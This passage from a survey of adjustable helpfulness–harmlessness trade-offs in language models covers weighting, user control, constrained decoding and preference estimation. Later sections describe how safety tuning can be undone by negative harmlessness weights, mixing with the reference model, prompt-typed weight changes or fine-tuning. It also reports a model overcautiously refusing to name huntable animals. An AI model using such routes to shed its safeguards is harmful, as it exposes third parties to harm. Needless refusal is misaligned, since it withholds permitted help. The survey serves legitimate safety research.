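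| Weight on helpfulness | Refusals, β = 1 | Helpfulness, β = 1 | Refusals, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 0.91 | 99.0% | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 29.2% | 1.20 | 40.0% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 1.46 | 0.4% | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 8.4% | 1.66 | 0.0% | 1.81 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 1.80 | 0.0% | 2.00 |

With β = 1, the first quarter of the scale adds about twice as much helpfulness as the last quarter. With β = 0.1, it adds almost five times as much, and nearly all the change in refusals happens before the halfway point. A user who starts at equal weights and turns helpfulness up would see almost no difference in how often the model refuses.

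Uneven steps are therefore not evidence against any particular method, since even a perfect MORLHF model or an exact mix of experts would have them. A developer could fix them by measuring the scores at many settings and relabelling the scale so that equal steps give equal changes in score. But the numbers on the scale would no longer be preference weights, and the relabelling would depend on the prompts used to measure the scores.

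Reversals are more serious, because a user who raises the weight on an objective then gets less of it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose detecting them with rank correlation, which compares the order of the settings by weight on an objective with their order by score on it. The result is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They recommend Kendall's version when only the order matters and Spearman's when larger differences in rank should count for more. The measure misses uneven steps, since every column of scores in the table above would get a 1 for helpfulness.

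Even an exact model can fail the test when two objectives agree. Suppose each response's harmlessness reward is three times its helpfulness reward. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the combined reward is (3 − 2w) times the helpfulness reward. Raising w makes the combined reward smaller relative to the KL penalty, so the model stays closer to the reference and becomes less helpful. This happens because the two rewards differ in scale, and a developer could prevent it by rescaling them before training.

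*One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with adjustable styles of movement, directly measures how much each objective changes per unit of its preference weight, and how much the other objectives change at the same time. Its selectivity score is the average intended change divided by the average unintended change. With only two objectives and weights that sum to one, this ratio would normally be 1 for any model, because raising one weight always lowers the other. It becomes informative with three or more objectives, where raising the weight on humour, for example, should ideally not disturb the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

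Language-model papers rarely report anything like this, so the evidence is limited to scattered observations, such as the reversals in Rewards-in-Context and the gaps in GenARM's front. On summarisation, Lee and colleagues found that many of MAESTRO's settings were worse on both objectives than some other setting, so a user adjusting the control would get unpredictable results. No single experiment has measured the response to each step for mixing, averaging and conditioning.

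### Training, memory and computation

Computing resources are easier to compare than quality. In the table, M is the number of objectives and N is the number of different weightings users want, which is normally much larger than M. The table draws on similar comparisons by Shi and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, and leaves out the resources used by the reward models that reinforcement learning needs during training.

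| Approach | Training runs | Models in memory | Forward passes per token | To add an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (MORLHF, MODPO) | N | one per weighting in use | 1 | a new run for every weighting |
| Prediction mixing | M | M | M | 1 run |
| Parameter averaging | M | one merged model per weighting in use | 1 | 1 run |
| Separate reward or value models | M small | 1 large and M small | 1 large and at least M small | 1 small run |
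| One scorer that takes the weights | 1 small | 1 large and 1 small | 1 large and 1 small | retrain the scorer |
| Conditioned model | 1 | 1 | 1 | retrain the model |

The memory column matters less when models are stored as low-rank adapters. The three scorers that Lin and colleagues trained for GenARM had 4.59 million learnable parameters in total, about 0.4% of the 1.1 billion in the model they were built on. Storing experts as adapters also saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the number of forward passes.

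The training times Lee and colleagues report are almost exactly proportional to the number of runs. A rewarded-soups expert and each of the 11 MORLHF runs took about 9.3 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's single run took 8.95. MAESTRO uses less compute because it needs only one run. With five objectives, training the experts would take about 46 GPU hours, while a conditioned model would take about 9 if one run were still enough. One run might not be enough, since the model would have far more combinations of objective weights to learn.

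For a busy service, the compute used for this training matters less than the compute used for generation. Saving 10 GPU hours of training is trivial next to running a second forward pass for every token. This favours parameter averaging and conditioned models. A conditioned model also lets users with different weights share a batch. Mixing suits a developer who has few users or is still deciding which objectives to offer, because trying a new weighting or replacing one expert is quick.

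### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test would start from one recent base model in at least two sizes. A team that developed none of the methods would train experts, conditioned models and scorers on the same data with the same reward models, and put the same effort into tuning each one. It would also train a separate MORLHF model at each of the 11 settings, with several seeds. At the model size Lee and colleagues used, five seeds of all 11 models would take about 510 GPU hours, which is a lot for a small university group but very little for a company that trains language models.

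The team would then compare the methods at each setting, at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so that no method could score higher just by moving further from it. Reward models not used in training would score the responses, as would people who did not know which method produced each one. The prompts would need to include ordinary questions as well as dangerous ones, to catch needless refusals, and some should call for long answers. A few settings should be ones the conditioned models never saw in training.

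The results at intermediate settings would decide the dispute. If mixed experts came within the seed-to-seed variation of MORLHF there, training for the trade-off would not improve quality, and developers could choose between the methods on cost. If a conditioned model matched MORLHF at those settings while mixed experts fell clearly short, Lee and colleagues' objection to combining experts would be right. Testing whole-response mixing on a sample of prompts would then show whether the shortfall came from token-by-token mixing, which better decoding could fix, or from the experts themselves.

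## The case for user control and the case for limits

Even if a method matched retraining at every setting, the question of who should choose the setting would remain. Some researchers think users should. Others accept user control only within limits set by the law or the developer. A third view is that the public should decide certain trade-offs together, and that everyone should then get the same result.

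### Why users should choose

Engineers who fix the balance before training have to guess because, as Rame and colleagues point out, the user's true reward is highly uncertain at that stage and preferences change over time. Developers may not even state the trade-off they have chosen, which leaves users who dislike it with nothing specific to object to. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) write in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that developers often lump helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the balance depends on the mix of training data or on raters' vague preferences.

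The guess also reflects the views of very few people, which Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call the "tyranny of the crowdworker" in *Personalisation within bounds*. Developers typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. About 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of the data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and five contractors supplied half the data in another project. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a model without settings is already implicitly personalised to its raters and to the developer's guidelines.

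This is probably the best argument for user control, because it means refusing to offer settings is not a neutral choice. But it equally supports asking a larger and more representative group of raters, which would improve the default without giving users any settings.

Sorensen and colleagues call the ideal of user control steerable pluralism. A model is steerably pluralistic if its responses are consistent with whatever value, culture or school of thought someone asks it to reflect. They distinguish this from presenting every reasonable answer at once (Overton pluralism) and from giving each answer as often as some population would (distributional pluralism). They worry that developers may tune a model so heavily towards one perspective that people who do not share it cannot use the model.

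Sorensen and colleagues have some evidence that tuning narrows a model's answers. They gave several models multiple-choice survey questions before and after alignment, and measured how far the models' answers were from those of real populations, with zero meaning an exact match. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for American answers and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese answers. Almost all the other models moved the same way. However, these results cover only a model's default behavior, and a tuned model might still adopt another perspective on request. Sorensen and colleagues say that researchers need to evaluate this further.

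They also propose a test for adjustable trade-offs. Let f be a rule for combining the scores on several objectives, such as a weighted sum, and let M_f be the model at the setting meant to serve f. The model is steerable if, for every f and every alternative f′,

f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

Nobody should do better by choosing a setting meant for someone else. A model that ignores its settings passes this test, because every setting then gives the same result. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suggest scoring models by the sum of f(M_f) over all the rules. When the rules are weighted sums, this ranks models in the same order as the average weighted return that Lee and colleagues report.

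*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes steerable pluralism as emphasising "user sovereignty", but the user is not the only party who might claim control. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the same ideal to organisations, which may want a model to follow their own policies faithfully. If a company and its customers prefer different balances between objectives, steerability does not settle whose preference should count. It can also be hard to tell from a model's answers whether it has adopted a policy. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* tested, models were about equally accurate in their final answers, even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

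Sorensen and colleagues want models that people can align to many attributes, but only "within an acceptable range". They suggest that developers may want to exclude hate speech, and they concede that any choice of acceptable attributes may be subjective or arbitrary.

### Control within limits

Kirk and colleagues try to say who should draw the range. Their 2023 framework has three tiers:

- The law sets the first tier, which covers material such as terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The company that provides the model must block it for everyone.
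- Companies set the second tier according to their own values. Either the model's provider or a company that builds an application on it can add restrictions, or requirements such as following a house style.
- Users decide everything else, including tone.

No tier can override the one above it. If a model provider rules out advice on making bombs, no user setting can allow it. The model should usually refuse a request that violates a legal limit, while it might respond to one that violates a company's own restriction with a warning or an offer of support.

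The main reason for limits is that a user's choice can hurt other people. Someone could adapt a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk, or to run frauds that exploit personal information about each victim. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) connect this to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people may do as they like provided they do not harm others, in a later version of the work, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They also list dangers to the user, such as dependency and the reinforcement of existing biases. Mill's principle gives little support for limits that protect users from themselves, so defending those limits requires a different argument, for instance that people do not always want on reflection what they choose in the moment.

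Much of this evidence is indirect. Kirk and colleagues base many of the risks they describe on research into social media and recommender systems, and in 2023 they acknowledged that much of their work relied on "informed speculation". The misuse risks are less speculative than the social ones, since people have already built models to produce toxic text in bulk.

The two versions also differ on how much developers should decide. The first suggested that personalised models might express different political views, but only within liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. The second leaves such questions to each developer, so one company might allow its model to take far-left or far-right positions while another permits only centrist ones. This is more realistic about what companies will do, but it returns a lot of power to developers, whose hidden choices prompted the demand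 for user control. Kirk and colleagues recognise that profit may influence the limits companies set.

They leave open which principles should determine what belongs in each tier, beyond what is already illegal. Enforcement is also incomplete, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can take an openly released model and offer a version without the limits.

### A minimum weight or a forbidden response

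How much a limit protects people depends on what it restricts. The simplest limit for an adjustable model would be a minimum weight on harmlessness, but this would not guarantee that the model's responses reach any particular level of harmlessness.

Suppose the developer in the toy case requires a weight of at least 0.25 on harmlessness, with β = 1. A user who chooses that minimum gets the full answer 57 per cent of the time and an average harmlessness score of 0.68. The reference model scores 0.85, and the minimum weight would have to be about 0.41 to match it. That figure would change with a different β, reward scale or set of prompts.

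The developer could instead forbid the full answer and let the weights divide the probability between the other two responses.

| User's setting | Answer with cautions | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight on helpfulness | 87% | 13% |
| Equal weights | 71% | 29% |
| All the weight on harmlessness | 48% | 52% |

Users still have considerable control over how often the model refuses, but none can get the forbidden response. This is close to what Kirk and colleagues describe. However, the developer needs a reliable way to recognise forbidden responses, and every mistake affects all users. In the toy case, the question was only mildly risky, so a blanket ban would also withhold the full answer from people who had a good reason to want it.

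### Defaults that people choose together

Some effects of personal settings appear only when many people use them. Kirk and colleagues worry that models that repeat each user's views could divide society into groups that no longer understand one another. Each user may be satisfied with their own setting, though nobody chose the overall result. A person who receives a flood of abusive comments also has no access to the settings used to generate them. These are the best reasons for settling some trade-offs collectively.

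Sorensen and colleagues suggest how this could work. Developers would recruit a jury that represents the relevant population, estimate how each member would score a response, and combine the scores with a welfare function. One family of welfare functions is

welfare = (average of j^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where j is a juror's score and α sets how much inequality matters. At α = 0, this is the ordinary average. At α = 1, the geometric mean takes its place, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest score. The extreme case resembles Son and colleagues' method of raising the worst-served objective, except that it protects the worst-served person.

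The choice of α can decide which response wins. Suppose ten jurors must pick one response in the toy case, and nine care only about helpfulness while the tenth cares only about harmlessness. The full answer averages 1.8 and the answer with cautions averages 1.5, so the full answer wins at α = 0. It loses at any α above about 0.63, and at α = 1 it scores zero because the tenth juror gave it zero.

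The result also depends on how strongly jurors express their preferences. If the tenth juror multiplied all their scores by four, the answer with cautions would win even at α = 0. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different people may not be comparable, that simple averaging can give fanatics too much influence, and that rules favouring the majority can harm minorities. Someone therefore still has to choose the jury, the scale and the rule for a collective decision.

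Two precedents are encouraging. Sorensen and colleagues point to a language model that DeepMind trained to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to any statement an individual had written. They also cite Twitter's Community Notes, which moderated misinformation by looking for agreement between users who often disagree. Both were used to find common ground on particular questions, which is easier than fixing a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for every possible request.

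Collective decisions conflict with user control only when they bind people who disagree with them, and then they work like any other limit. If the public only chooses the default, users can still change it.

### What OpenAI lets people change

OpenAI's published rules combine wide user control with fixed limits. An October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's account of how its models should behave, aims to give users as much autonomy and ability to customise the assistant as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this structure.

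Hard rules apply to everyone, and neither users nor developers can override them. Most prohibit behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users. Additional protections apply to users under 18.

Everything else is a default. The model can adjust its tone and style to the context without an explicit request, but it needs one to change its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, so that a shift in factual stance stays visible.

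These rules divide harmlessness into hard rules and defaults that users can sometimes override. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but it should generally agree to "roast" a user who asks for it, even though the request conflicts with a default against abuse. A single setting that lowered harmlessness everywhere would not fit this scheme, because it would weaken the hard rules as well as the defaults.

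OpenAI does not treat harm to other people as enough reason for a hard rule. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and OpenAI counts insisting that the user first justify the business ethically as a violation. Tobacco harms far more people than the user, but OpenAI says it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary.

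Developers who build on the models have similar freedom. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, a summary of the February 2025 version, they could change the assistant's communication style, set content preferences and give it a specialised role, but could not have it pose as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda.

The personal settings OpenAI mentions are custom instructions and memory, which work through text or stored information about the user rather than numerical weights on objectives. Kirk and colleagues describe other products, including tutors that adjust their tone and level of reasoning, and companion apps with customisable personalities. None of these settings or products gives users a control for harmlessness, although some users of companion apps have tried to get the characters to break the rules on sexual content.

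OpenAI says it has made many changes to its rules in response to public feedback, some of it gathered through deliberate efforts to get democratic input, but its own staff approve the final text. One stated goal of the rules is to maintain the company's "license to operate", so some limits may protect OpenAI as well as the public. The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead of what they do now, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models do not yet follow them fully.

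### Where the positions divide

Most people would probably let users choose a sarcastic tone but not a setting that provides instructions for a bomb. Supporters of user control and supporters of limits disagree about cases in between, such as political persuasion or a companion designed to keep someone talking, where the harm is uncertain or falls partly on people who have no say. Letting users set a weight for each objective makes these cases harder, because they set it before anyone knows what the questions will be. Someone who lowers the weight on harmlessness to get blunter criticism of an essay may also lower it for a later question about poisons.

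User control also assumes that someone can learn the user's weights. If users cannot state their preferences, a program has to infer them, and Kirk and colleagues warn that this may mean profiling people without their consent. The program's designers would then make many of the decisions that user control was meant to take from engineers.

A more basic disagreement is over whether weights can express values at all. Sorensen and colleagues note that many philosophers believe some values are incommensurable, meaning that people can't trade them off on a common scale. They accept that their test for adjustable trade-offs is incompatible with this view, and their jury method also assumes a common scale. The objection applies less to hard rules, because a developer can forbid help with a bomb without deciding how much helpfulness the ban is worth.

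## What happens when harmlessness is turned down

Shi and colleagues combined two experts tuned from Alpaca-7B, one for general quality and one for safety, and set the weight on harmlessness below zero to favour responses with low harmlessness scores. The average harmlessness score fell from −8.26, with all the weight on helpfulness, to −14.88 at the most negative weight they tried. Helpfulness rose from 7.28 to 8.68 and then fell to 7.49, so the most harmful setting was hardly more helpful than the starting point. The first step below zero accounted for more than half of the fall in harmlessness but raised helpfulness by only 0.17.

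They conclude that tuning a model towards a reward also teaches it the opposite of that reward. By the closed form, comparing the tuned model with its reference model recovers the reward, which can then be used to penalize responses as easily as to favor them. A safety-tuned model and its reference model therefore together contain the information needed to undo the tuning.

Liu and colleagues give a simpler demonstration with Zephyr-7B. The fully tuned model advised against an illegal request. At a strength setting of zero, which uses only the reference model, the response complied fully, and at one sixth, the mix of the two models partly complied after a disclaimer. This is a single example, and since the reference model complies on its own, it mainly shows that safety tuning offers little protection against someone who can also run the reference model. Raising the strength to 10 didn't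 help either, because the response started to lose coherence.

Too much weight on harmlessness also makes a model less helpful. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model that Lee and colleagues trained refused to name animals that people can hunt for fun. Hunting is legal in many places, so the refusal probably prevented no harm. Developers therefore want a limit that stops dangerous responses without making the model refuse ordinary questions.

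### Why a weighted sum has no minimum

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can always make up for a loss on another, and the weights set how large that gain must be. Suppose a harmful response scores −1 on harmlessness. At equal weights, it beats the toy case's cautious answer, which scores 1.5 on both objectives, if its helpfulness score is above 4. If the weight on harmlessness rises to 0.8, it needs a helpfulness score above 11.5.

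Real reward models have a limited range, so a developer could weight harmlessness so heavily that no harmful response outscored a harmless one. That would push the model towards refusing questions about hunting. Harmful responses would still be possible, because the closed form multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so even the lowest-ranked response keeps some chance of appearing. RMOD, which raises the lowest score, doesn't guarantee a minimum score either.

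### A limit on average harm

The obvious alternative is to treat harmlessness as a constraint. Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, does this. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe it, developers train a reward model r for helpfulness and a separate cost model c for harmfulness, and then

maximise average r − β · KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to average c ≤ τ

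where τ is the amount of harm the developer will accept. The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge a price λ for each unit of cost and maximise r − λc instead. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. (It is unrelated to the strength setting, which also goes by λ.) If the average cost is above the limit, the price is too low. If the average cost is below the limit and the price is above zero, the price is too high.

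In the toy case, suppose the developer requires an average harmlessness score of at least 1. With β = 1, a multiplier of 0.88 on the harmlessness score just meets this requirement. The model then gives the full answer 37 per cent of the time, the cautious answer 51 per cent and the refusal 12 per cent. This is still the solution to a weighted sum, with weights of 0.53 and 0.47 and a β of 0.53, but the developer only has to state the level of harmlessness, and the program works out the weight.

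The example also shows the method's main weakness, that the limit applies only to the average. More than a third of the responses are still the full answer, which has the lowest harmlessness score. The average also covers all prompts, so a service could meet its limit while handling a few dangerous questions very badly if it also answered thousands of ordinary ones.

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, moves the calculation from training to generation. The unchanged model generates several responses to each of a small set of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. Raising λ never increases the expected cost, so a binary search finds the value at which the cost meets the limit. An existing decoding method can then use r − λc as its score. With best-of-N sampling, for example, the model writes N complete responses and the program returns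 the highest-scoring one. Changing the limit requires a new search but no training.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the right value as the number of prompts and responses grows. However, their bound is too loose for a developer to work out how many to use. If β and the largest possible reward, cost and λ are all 1, one term in the bound falls to 0.1 only with more than 200 million responses per prompt. The prompts used for the search may also differ from those that real users send. They suggest repeating the search on resampled prompts and choosing one of the higher resulting values of λ, but they have no theory for this.

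Their experiments are more reassuring. With best-of-N sampling on two 3-billion-parameter models, the average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calibrated value. Above that value, responses met the limit but were less helpful than they needed to be. The calibrated value also met the limit on an 8-billion-parameter model. This check was worth making because best-of-N only approximates the distribution the theory describes.

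They then compared methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, using a different pair of reward and cost models as judges. For the Llama model, calibrated best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the model unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which builds the constraint into DPO training, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF was the best overall. LARA was much less successful when applied one token at a time, where it is only a heuristic. Those versions were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful.

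The results were less favourable with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which rated best-of-N about the same whether the harm penalty was absent, calibrated or excessive. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it may have been rating general quality both times. This is plausible, but the only evidence that calibration helps then comes from the reward and cost models, and human judgements would be more convincing.

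### Thresholds during generation

LARA sets the weight on harmlessness before anyone uses the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which recomputes this weight for every token. The method builds on satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for pursuing one main goal while requiring the others only to be good enough. In an initial test, the researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with Zephyr-7B and scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The researchers conclude that a model need only pass such a threshold, and that higher scores bring little benefit. This threshold is not very strict for a safety limit, since up to a tenth of the responses that passed could still be harmful.

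At each step, SITAlign takes ten candidate tokens from the model and samples continuations of each to estimate the final reward on every objective. It then computes a multiplier for each threshold and uses the multipliers to shift the token probabilities. Solving for the exact multipliers would take too long, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation. Each threshold applies to the expected reward over possible next tokens, and if none of the ten candidates leads to a safe response, no multiplier can produce one. The paper's theory bounds the loss in a quantity that combines reward with threshold violations, but it does not show how often a finished response will miss a threshold.

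On PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent better than MOD's. SITAlign met its threshold for harmlessness, but MOD scored higher on that objective. The two methods therefore made different trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and giving helpfulness more weight in MOD might have closed some of the gap.

The threshold was also lenient. The researchers set it so that SITAlign's response would be at least as harmless as that of the baseline, a model aligned for helpfulness, in only half of the comparisons. A higher threshold improved harmlessness slightly before the gains levelled off, and it reduced helpfulness.

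InferenceGuard, the method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), limits the harm in each response. It gives every response a budget and subtracts a harm score for each new piece of text. With a budget of 10, passages that score 3, 4 and 2 leave 1. A continuation that scores 2 would exceed the budget, so it receives a very large penalty. Scores cannot be negative, so a polite ending cannot offset something harmful earlier in the response.

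The program generates several continuations at a time and keeps the best. When it can only measure harm in finished responses, a small trained network predicts whether an unfinished one will end within the allowed limit.

Ji and colleagues prove that the best possible policy under this rule stays within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, 91.04 per cent of responses stayed within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety tuning, and 100 per cent did with Beaver-7B, which had already been safety-tuned. The proof applies to an exact optimum, but the program tested searches a limited number of continuations, and a model without safety tuning may not generate a safe one.

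Ji and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier penalty to several other decoding methods. Some had a reasonable average cost, but none kept responses within the limit. They were also too cautious when a response was already safe, which reduced its reward. These failures are what one would expect from a limit on the average, and they are a good reason to prefer a limit on each response where harm is serious.

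Both kinds of limit are only as good as the cost model that measures harm. In these tests, a response counts as safe if that model gives it a total of 10 or less. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) to future work, although people who want harmful responses are likely to try them.

### Permitted ranges

A developer could instead keep the ordinary weights and restrict their range. Banning negative weights would have excluded every setting in Shi and colleagues' test that scored below −8.26. The rule is easy to enforce and requires no extra computation during generation. But −8.26 was the score with zero weight on harmlessness, so a service with higher standards would need a positive minimum weight.

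LARA's calibration suggests a way to choose a minimum weight for harmlessness. The developer could measure average harmlessness at several weights and permit only those that meet the standard. This minimum would have LARA's weaknesses, since it would constrain only average harmlessness, and only on prompts like those tested.

A strength setting needs both a lower and an upper limit. In Liu and colleagues' demonstration, one sixth was too low and 10 was too high. A provider that offered both weight and strength settings would have to test them in combination, because a weight that is acceptable at one strength may not be acceptable at another.

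### Settings written in words

Organisations often want to allow one kind of risky content and forbid another. A games company, for example, may need scenes with blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A single weight cannot express that because it treats harmlessness as one quantity. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) presents CoSA, a framework that lets organisations describe what they want in ordinary language.

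In CoSA, an authorised person, such as a safety expert at the games company, writes a description of what the model may and may not produce. The model's provider reviews the description and revises it if necessary. It then puts the approved text in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, and gives the company access to the model with that prompt in place. End users never have direct access to the adjustable model, so they cannot supply their own description.

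The model needs training to reliably follow written descriptions of which risks are allowed. Zhang and colleagues sorted the risks in their training prompts into eight categories. Allowing or forbidding each one gives 256 combinations, which ten templates turned into 2,560 descriptions. They paired each prompt with four descriptions, only some of which allowed the content it asked for. They then generated several responses and gave each an error score, with a small penalty for each allowed risk, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each forbidden risk. Fine-tuning and DPO trained the model to prefer responses with lower error. A response containing a forbidden risk could never be the preferred one, however helpful it was.

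The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,200 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The new descriptions involved kinds of risk that the researchers had held out of training. For the filter in the last row, the trained model checks its own responses and replaces any it classifies as unsafe with a refusal.

| Method | Helpful and within the rules, familiar descriptions | Helpful but against the rules, familiar | Helpful and within the rules, new descriptions | Helpful but against the rules, new |
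|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt, no extra training | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Same, with five examples | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSA training | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSA training with a filter | 45.5% | 3.0% | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Training more than doubled both the share of useful, permitted responses and the share that broke the rules. On new descriptions, the filter removed about half of the violations but lowered the share of useful responses by six percentage points. A games company might reasonably choose to use the filter or leave it out. A 4 per cent violation rate is far too high for content that could help someone cause serious injury.

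Zhang and colleagues also wrote a smaller test of 200 prompts based on five realistic cases, and had people judge the responses. The trained model gave a helpful response within the rules to 77 per cent of the prompts and broke the rules on 8 per cent, or 16 prompts. The hardest prompts asked for something allowed and something forbidden at once.

Their summary measure, the CoSA-Score, adds the helpfulness of each permitted response, subtracts that of each response that breaks the rules, and counts refusals as zero. The trained model scored 0.597 despite 16 violations. Another version of Llama, with human reviewers catching every violation, scored lower, at 0.580, because only 64.5 per cent of its responses were helpful and permitted. As with weighted sums, enough helpful responses can make up for harmful ones. Checking whether a model meets a safety limit therefore requires reporting the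 violation rate separately.

### Hosted and downloadable models

All these limits depend on who controls generation. The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own machines, so it can reject weights outside the permitted range, discard a response that exceeds its harm budget, and review a written description before it takes effect. Liu and colleagues' method needs the raw predictions of both the tuned model and the reference model, so a customer who receives only finished text cannot use it to weaken the tuning.

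The provider still has to prevent users from changing its settings. Lee and colleagues' model takes its weights from a sentence in the prompt, so a user could change them by typing another sentence. Providers can train a model to prioritise their instructions over the user's. Zhang and colleagues say this reduces unauthorised attempts to change safety descriptions, although it did not make a model better at following the descriptions.

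Fine-tuning is another way around the limits, and some providers sell it as a service. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o, a hosted model, that refused far less often. Its MT-Bench score fell only from 9.03 to 8.98 out of 10, so it lost little general ability. A provider that offers fine-tuning therefore has to check the resulting models as well as the settings.

The developer of a downloadable model cannot enforce any of these limits, because thresholds, budgets, ranges and filters are part of the software around the model, and whoever runs the model can change that software or leave it out. Safety tuning is part of the parameters, so it comes with the download, but further tuning can weaken it. If the developer has also released the reference model, users can run that instead.

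The developer could remove the easiest ways to turn harmlessness down by releasing one tuned model without its reference model or the separate experts. But people with legitimate reasons to adjust the balance would lose the parts they need, and someone determined to remove the refusals could still fine-tune the model.

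## Whether a person's weights can be found out

Someone has to choose the weights, within any limits the provider sets. The doctoral dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* argues that weights are hard to quantify in practice, since it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply, and that users seldom state them explicitly.

A person's weights set an exchange rate between rewards. Someone who weights helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4 would give up as much as 1.5 points of harmlessness reward to gain one point of helpfulness reward. But people can't find such numbers by introspection, because the right weights depend on the developer's reward scales, which they have never seen.

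In the dissertation's own method, the user only names the objective that should come first, and the model switches to an output layer trained to favour it. This is easy for the user, but with two objectives there are only two settings to choose from. Other recent methods still require numbers from the user. Lee and colleagues take percentages in the prompt, and Luo and colleagues treat inferring a user's preferences as outside their scope.

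A program could instead show people pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and work out the weights from their choices.

### How much a choice reveals

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, with the weighted sum as the reward. Suppose response A scores d₁ higher than response B on helpfulness and d₂ higher on harmlessness. A person with weight w on helpfulness prefers A with probability

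P = σ(w·d₁ + (1 − w)·d₂)

The estimate of w is the value that makes the person's actual choices most probable, which is a form of logistic regression. After n choices between pairs with the same differences, its standard error is approximately

1 / (|d₁ − d₂| · √(n · P · (1 − P)))

If a person's true weight on helpfulness is 0.7, and response A is one point more helpful and one point less harmless than response B, the weighted difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. They would then choose A only 60 per cent of the time. After 20 such choices, the standard error of the estimated weight is 0.23, and a 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.25 to the maximum of 1.

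| Difference in helpfulness and harmlessness | Chance of picking the more helpful response | Standard error after 20 choices | Standard error after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 60% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 3, −3 | 77% | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1.8, −4.2 | 50% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Larger differences between the two responses make the estimate much more accurate, but only up to a point. With differences of 10 and −10, this person picks the more helpful response 98 per cent of the time, so most answers add almost no information, and the standard error after 20 choices is still about 0.08. The pair in the last row gives a more accurate estimate because its two differences cancel out for this person, which makes the answer hard to predict. Finding such a pair requires a rough idea of w, so it makes sense to choose each question based on the earlier answers.

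The number of choices needed also depends on how fine a distinction the program has to make. If it only has to tell people who care solely about helpfulness from those who care solely about harmlessness, the majority of five choices is right 88 per cent of the time, even with the weakest pairs in the table. Telling a weight of 0.6 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence needs a standard error of about 0.05, which would take more than 400 choices between pairs that weak.

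A rough estimate can also be worse than none. If people's weights are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, giving everyone 0.5 produces a typical error of 0.2. An estimate from 20 of the weakest pairs has a typical error of 0.23, so personalising the model with it would be slightly worse than using 0.5 for everyone. Combining the estimate with the population average, each weighted by its reliability, reduces the error to about 0.15. This is a good reason to learn what people have in common before learning about an individual.

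All these figures assume that everyone chooses equally consistently. If some people are twice as consistent as others, the 60 per cent rate could come from a weight of 0.7, from a more consistent person with a weight of 0.6, or from a less consistent person with a weight of 0.9. More pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations. Pairs that differ only by one point on helpfulness would distinguish between them, because the three people would pick the more helpful response 67, 77 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively.

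### Questions chosen for each person

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) puts most of these ideas into practice with a method called PReF. According to the paper, earlier methods for personalised decoding, such as PAD, assume that someone has already defined the reward functions and that users state their preferences. PReF learns both the reward functions and the preferences from choices.

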